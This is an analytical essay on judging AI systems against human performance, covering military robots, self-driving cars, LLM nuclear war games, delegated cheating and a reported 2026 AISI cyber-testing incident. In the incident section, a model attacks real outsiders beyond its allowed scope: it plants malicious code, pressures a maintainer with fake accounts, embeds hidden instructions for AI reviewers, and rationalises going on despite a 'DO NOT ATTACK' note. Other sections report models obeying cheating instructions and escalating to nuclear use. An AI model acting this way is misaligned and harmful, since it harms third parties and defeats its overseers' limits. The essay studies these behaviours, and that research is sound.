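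In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a version of the test with 299 American adults, who read explanations of why various acts were right or wrong, some written by people and some by GPT-4. Readers who didn't know that GPT-4 had written any of them rated its explanations better on nearly every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. When the researchers then asked which ones came from a computer, readers guessed right more often than chance, perhaps because GPT-4's were better. GPT-4 therefore failed the version of the test based on telling the two apart and passed the version based on quality, but neither result shows how it would act.

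Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to using imitation at all, because a machine can deceive a judge, reason badly and still sound right, or do only as well as a person when it could do better. They would rather verify the machine by designing it to make decisions according to norms an engineer can inspect. Their point about deception is strong, because an AI waiting for its chance to seize power would imitate a decent person for as long as anybody was judging it. But verification suits systems built from written rules, and language models are not built that way. Bohn defends a test of behaviour in *The Moral Turing Test*, and something like it is still most of what developers have for evaluating language models.

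### Soldiers as the standard

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for judging military robots against human soldiers. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that robots would not obey the laws of war perfectly but could eventually obey them better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until someone is clearly an enemy. Its judgment isn't clouded by anger or panic. It also needn't distort new information to fit existing beliefs, as the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* may have done in 1988 when they mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed 290 people.

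As evidence of how soldiers behave, he used an Army mental health team's 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq.

| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that all non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
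| Had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 4% | 7% |

About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or by damaging their property unnecessarily. Troops who were very angry or had seen a lot of combat were nearly twice as likely to say so. This supports Arkin's view that emotion causes some of the abuse, though angry troops may also have served in the most violent places.

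The survey is a poor yardstick for a weapon. It covered attitudes, physical assaults and property damage, but not how often troops killed people unlawfully, which is the most important comparison. The troops were also reporting their own misconduct, so the true figures may be higher.

Critics objected that Arkin was comparing real soldiers with an imaginary robot. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey argued that no robot could reliably tell a civilian from a fighter, partly because nobody has a definition of "civilian" precise enough to program. AI has improved since then, but a better camera still can't show whether a farmer with a rifle is guarding his sheep or waiting to ambush someone. Arkin accepted part of this criticism and later supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they could meet his standard.

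Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that removing emotion removes compassion along with anger. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, and a dictator using robots would not face that risk. Arkin wanted his robots to be able to refuse unlawful orders, but whoever owned the robots could change what counted as unlawful.

The human standard can also rise. Christopher Warner and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2011 on an American brigade in Iraq trained in battlefield ethics. The share of soldiers reporting unnecessary damage to property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%. The study had no untrained comparison group, and the trained soldiers knew which answers their officers wanted. Still, a robot slightly better than the troops of 2006 might be worse than the same troops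 after a few hours of training.

The comparison with humans also has a legal problem. The laws of war forbid certain acts however often other people commit them. A soldier who murders one prisoner can't defend himself by showing that others in his unit murdered more. Similarly, "fewer war crimes than a human" may be a reason to prefer one weapon to another, but it doesn't make either lawful.

### Drivers as the standard

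Traffic lawmakers have thought harder about which human to use as the benchmark. Before Britain legislated on self-driving cars, its law commissions consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted the first. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at making the roads safer than they would be without self-driving cars.

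The average would have been a lower bar. Suppose that 95% of miles have a careful driver at the wheel, who crashes once per million miles, and the other 5% have a drunk or exhausted driver, who crashes 20 times per million miles. The average is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95

A car that exactly matched the average driver would crash almost twice as often as a careful one.

The "careful and competent" standard is familiar from the offence of careless driving, where magistrates compare the accused with an imagined good driver. It works well in court because the magistrates can look at one particular mistake. It is harder to apply to a fleet of self-driving cars, because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers.

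Studies of Waymo's driverless taxis mostly use the average instead. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo must report even minor crashes to the American government, but people often don't report theirs to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes. They left out motorways and lorries because Waymo's taxis were driving on ordinary streets. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drove most, since a mile in central San Francisco is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb.

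After these adjustments, Waymo's taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt. The adjustments are debatable, and most of the people who made them are Waymo employees, but only a very large error could explain a gap of that size.

A study with the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's liability claims with those of human drivers. Such claims mostly depend on who was at fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two claims for bodily injury, while human drivers would have had about 26. Waymo still had 90% fewer of these claims than people driving recent cars, which have automatic braking and similar features.

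Waymo has also built something close to the careful driver of the British Act. Its engineers wrote a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the hazard, which no person manages all day. In 2022 they reconstructed 16 fatal crashes from Arizona and put the model in place of the driver who had to react to someone else's mistake. The model would have avoided 10 of the crashes (62.5%) and Waymo's software 12 (75%), a small difference in a small sample. The comparison also covers only reactions, and not the precautions a careful driver takes before anything has gone wrong, such as slowing down near a school.

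Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American drivers have about 1.16 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so we would expect 0.66 over 56.7 million miles. A fleet as deadly as the average driver would have a 52% chance (e^(−0.66)) of driving that far without a fatal crash. By September 2025 Waymo had driven 127 million miles, and the chance over that distance would be about 23%. The evidence that its taxis injure fewer people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they kill fewer.

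Human performance is an unusually good benchmark for automated driving. Crashes are easy to count, human and automated drivers do the same job on the same streets, and a crash harms only the people nearby. Few of the decisions that worry people about powerful AI have even two of these features.

### People and models in simulated crises

There are almost no examples of human conduct in nuclear war to compare machines with. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random accident sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

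At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

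GPT-5.2's 14% rate of all-out war comes entirely from accidents that escalated its slightly less extreme choices. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, so testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem cautious.

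Payne offers two explanations for the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Or people may be less restrained than we suppose. We have only 80 years of experience to judge from, and no crisis between great powers in that time has ended in nuclear use.

Human players could have helped to decide between these explanations, but Payne's games had none. History is an imperfect substitute. Kennedy and Khrushchev made concessions when the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. But war would have killed their own children, which gave them a reason for restraint that players in a game don't have. A fairer comparison is with people who were also playing a game. Reid Pauly studied the records of American war games from the Cold War in *Would U.S. Leaders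 Push the Button?* (2018) and found that the officials and experts who played were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Yet a large American exercise in 1983, Proud Prophet, ended in a simulated nuclear war. These games had different rules from Payne's, so they suggest that the models were unusually aggressive, but not by how much.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave people and language models the same war game. They divided 107 national security experts into 21 teams and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate similar teams. In a fictional crisis near Taiwan, each team first set the rules for using a new AI weapon, then had to plan a response after learning that the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members.

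GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. The models were more likely to escalate than the experts in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than people, which overstates the results. Both models are also long out of date.

More strangely, when Lamparth and colleagues told the models to simulate teams of pacifists or of "aggressive sociopaths", it made no significant difference to what the teams did. The simulated players also agreed with one another far too readily. Real teams include people who object, and their objections affect the average decision across teams. The models had apparently learned what a crisis team usually decides, but not how different people would influence the decision.

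The design of a war game can affect an AI's behavior as much as the choice of model. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran three small tests with two AI-controlled countries in a border dispute. In the first two, the models set their own aims and found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear launches soon followed. They also let the models describe their moves freely, whereas Payne's models chose from a list. With only a few runs of each test, they can't say which difference mattered.

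In War on the Rocks (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the training text, which covers coercion and deterrence far more than how to back down. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds some support, finding that certain models recommend a nuclear strike less often when asked in Japanese than in English. That would make sense if Japanese writing treats nuclear weapons with more horror. The finding also complicates comparisons with people, because a model's score can depend on which language the researcher used.

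Some war games use a different human yardstick. For *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, military attachés from NATO countries faced an AI that played Russia through about a day of crisis. The attachés and outside experts on Russia then judged how plausible its behaviour was. This is sensible for training diplomats, but safety needs a separate test, because an AI would deserve top marks for plausibility if it escalated exactly as an aggressive government would.

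### Dishonesty by proxy

Nils Köbis and colleagues compared people and AI directly in a 2025 *Nature* paper, which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. Most of the studies used a game in which participants report die rolls for money. When people reported their own rolls, about 95% were honest. When they delegated the reporting to a program and had to write its rules, about 75% were honest. When they could instead set a dial between "accuracy" and "profit", only 12% to 16% chose full honesty. People seem to have found it easier to seek the profit from lying when they didn't have to tell the program to lie.

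The researchers then had people write instructions for an agent, either another person or a language model. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents obeyed roughly 25% to 40% of the time, although cheating would have earned them money too. The models obeyed roughly 60% to 95% of the time. A message forbidding cheating in this particular task reduced the models' compliance much more than general appeals to be ethical did.

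The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the studies have an advantage over most tests of AI because they gave the human agents the same instructions as the models. The comparison also shows that AI could make it easier to get help with cheating, a danger that a test of the AI alone would miss. A dishonest manager might have to ask three people before finding one willing to cheat, but he would rarely have to ask twice with a model that obeys 90% of the time.

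In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave four models and a representative sample of Americans the same moral problems. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In moral dilemmas, though, they were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice. Whether these models were "as good as a person" therefore depends on which result is considered.

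### The July 2026 incident

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a more serious case. It had set several models a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise ran 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 to its model Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122 runs.

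In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the real target might install. It submitted the code to a stranger's project, created fake accounts to pressure him to accept it, and left hidden instructions for any AI assistant that might review the code. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the attack in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, such as that the software's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack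 every time in the exercise. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The model often justified itself badly. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, in 90% of its answers it treated one of his files, which held instructions for an AI coding assistant, as a sign that he was part of the exercise, though many real programmers have such a file. In 12% of its answers, it argued that the world must be artificial because the date was 2026, although that was the correct date. All of its clearly invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that would let it continue.

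Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios to find out how common such attacks were. In each scenario, the model had already failed several times to complete the exercise by permitted means.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
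| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These figures are good evidence that the models differ a great deal and that Mythos 5 was by far the worst of the eight. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic's later models are safer, because those models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it received were fabricated. Judging the models on these figures doesn't require knowing how people behave, because the attack was outside the task and would have been wrong even if every human tester did the same.

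No people took the test, so we can't tell from the figures whether any of these models behaves worse than a person would. A professional security tester would probably almost never attack a stranger's software to finish an exercise, but we can be less sure about a teenager in a hacking contest with a large prize. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports AISI's statement that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. People given the same loose instructions might also have misjudged what was allowed.

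Mythos 5's behavior also doesn't show that its motives were inhuman. People find bad reasons for what they already want to do, and most of the leaders in Bendahan's study hurt their followers after saying that a responsible leader wouldn't. A human comparison group would show whether the gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did was wider than it is in people, or only easier to measure.

Such a group needn't be very large. If 30 professional testers went through one scenario each and none of them tried to attack an outsider, we could be 95% confident that the true rate among such people was below about 9.5%, because

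1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

That would be enough to say that Mythos 5, at 60%, behaved worse than the professionals, but not to distinguish them from Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing that professionals do it less than 1% of the time would take about 300 of them, and skilled testers are expensive. Their conduct would also need careful scoring, since some people would leave the stranger alone only because they didn't know how to attack him, just as Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped.

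In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and other AISI scientists compared research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes and read too much human meaning into what the animals did. They asked for proper control conditions. The later AISI study meets much of that request with its edited summaries and hundreds of repeated runs, though it compares models only with other models.

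### Speed, numbers and sanctions

Even a perfect comparison with humans would leave out some differences that matter, such as speed. A clerk who makes 20 decisions a day and gets one in 10,000 seriously wrong will make a serious mistake about once every 500 working days. An AI with a tenth of that error rate that makes 20,000 decisions a day will make one about every five days. It is ten times better than the clerk per decision but makes 100 times as many serious mistakes over the same period. This problem hardly arises with taxis, because people want to travel only so far, but there is no such limit on the number of emails or trades an AI can make.

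The AI's speed also leaves people less time to step in. A colleague who notices a clerk behaving oddly in the morning can speak to the manager before lunch. In that time, the AI would make another 10,000 decisions.

Copies of a model also share its faults, so a low average error rate can hide a risk that they will all fail together. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's taxis could drive through a junction with dead lights, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe. So many asked at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary taxis blocked junctions around the city until Waymo suspended the service. Human drivers coped badly too, but they didn't all wait for the same few people. The number of injuries per million miles would not have revealed this risk.

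Shared faults also affect testing. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak on a scale with the butcher's thumb on it, where weighing it 100 times gives a very precise wrong answer. A hundred different people have different faults, some of which skew the result in the opposite direction.

Copies can also help one another. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent in the July exercise posted its account's login details publicly so that other agents doing the same exercise could use them, and later added instructions for working together. A rate per run is calculated as if each agent acted alone, so it would leave out most of the danger if one agent in 100 could recruit the other 99.

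Sanctions complicate the comparison most, because they have already shaped the human figures. A driver who speeds risks losing her licence or dying in a crash. A tester who did what Mythos 5 did would risk prison and would probably never work in security again. Surveys and crash records therefore describe people with a lot to lose, who would presumably behave worse if they faced no consequences. An AI that matches their record without any such threat has, in a sense, better motives than they do. But a developer who gave an AI a careful driver's motives, without the risk of punishment or death, could not expect it to match her record.

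The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues for punishing future robots that can form and revise their own beliefs, desires and values. It is hard to see how to punish a model that has no savings, career or family. Deleting one copy leaves the others unchanged, and deleting all of them is close to what a developer does anyway when a better version is ready. Retraining may prevent a repeat, but it would do so by repairing the model rather than deterring it.

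The British Act puts the sanctions on people instead. Someone sitting in an authorised self-driving car is not responsible for how it drives, but the company behind the car can face fines or lose its authorisation. This gives the company much the same reason to be careful that the driver used to have. The arrangement works as long as the company can correct the car or take it off the road, as it clearly can with a taxi. If a developer could no longer stop a powerful agent it had built, fining the developer would not make the agent any more careful.
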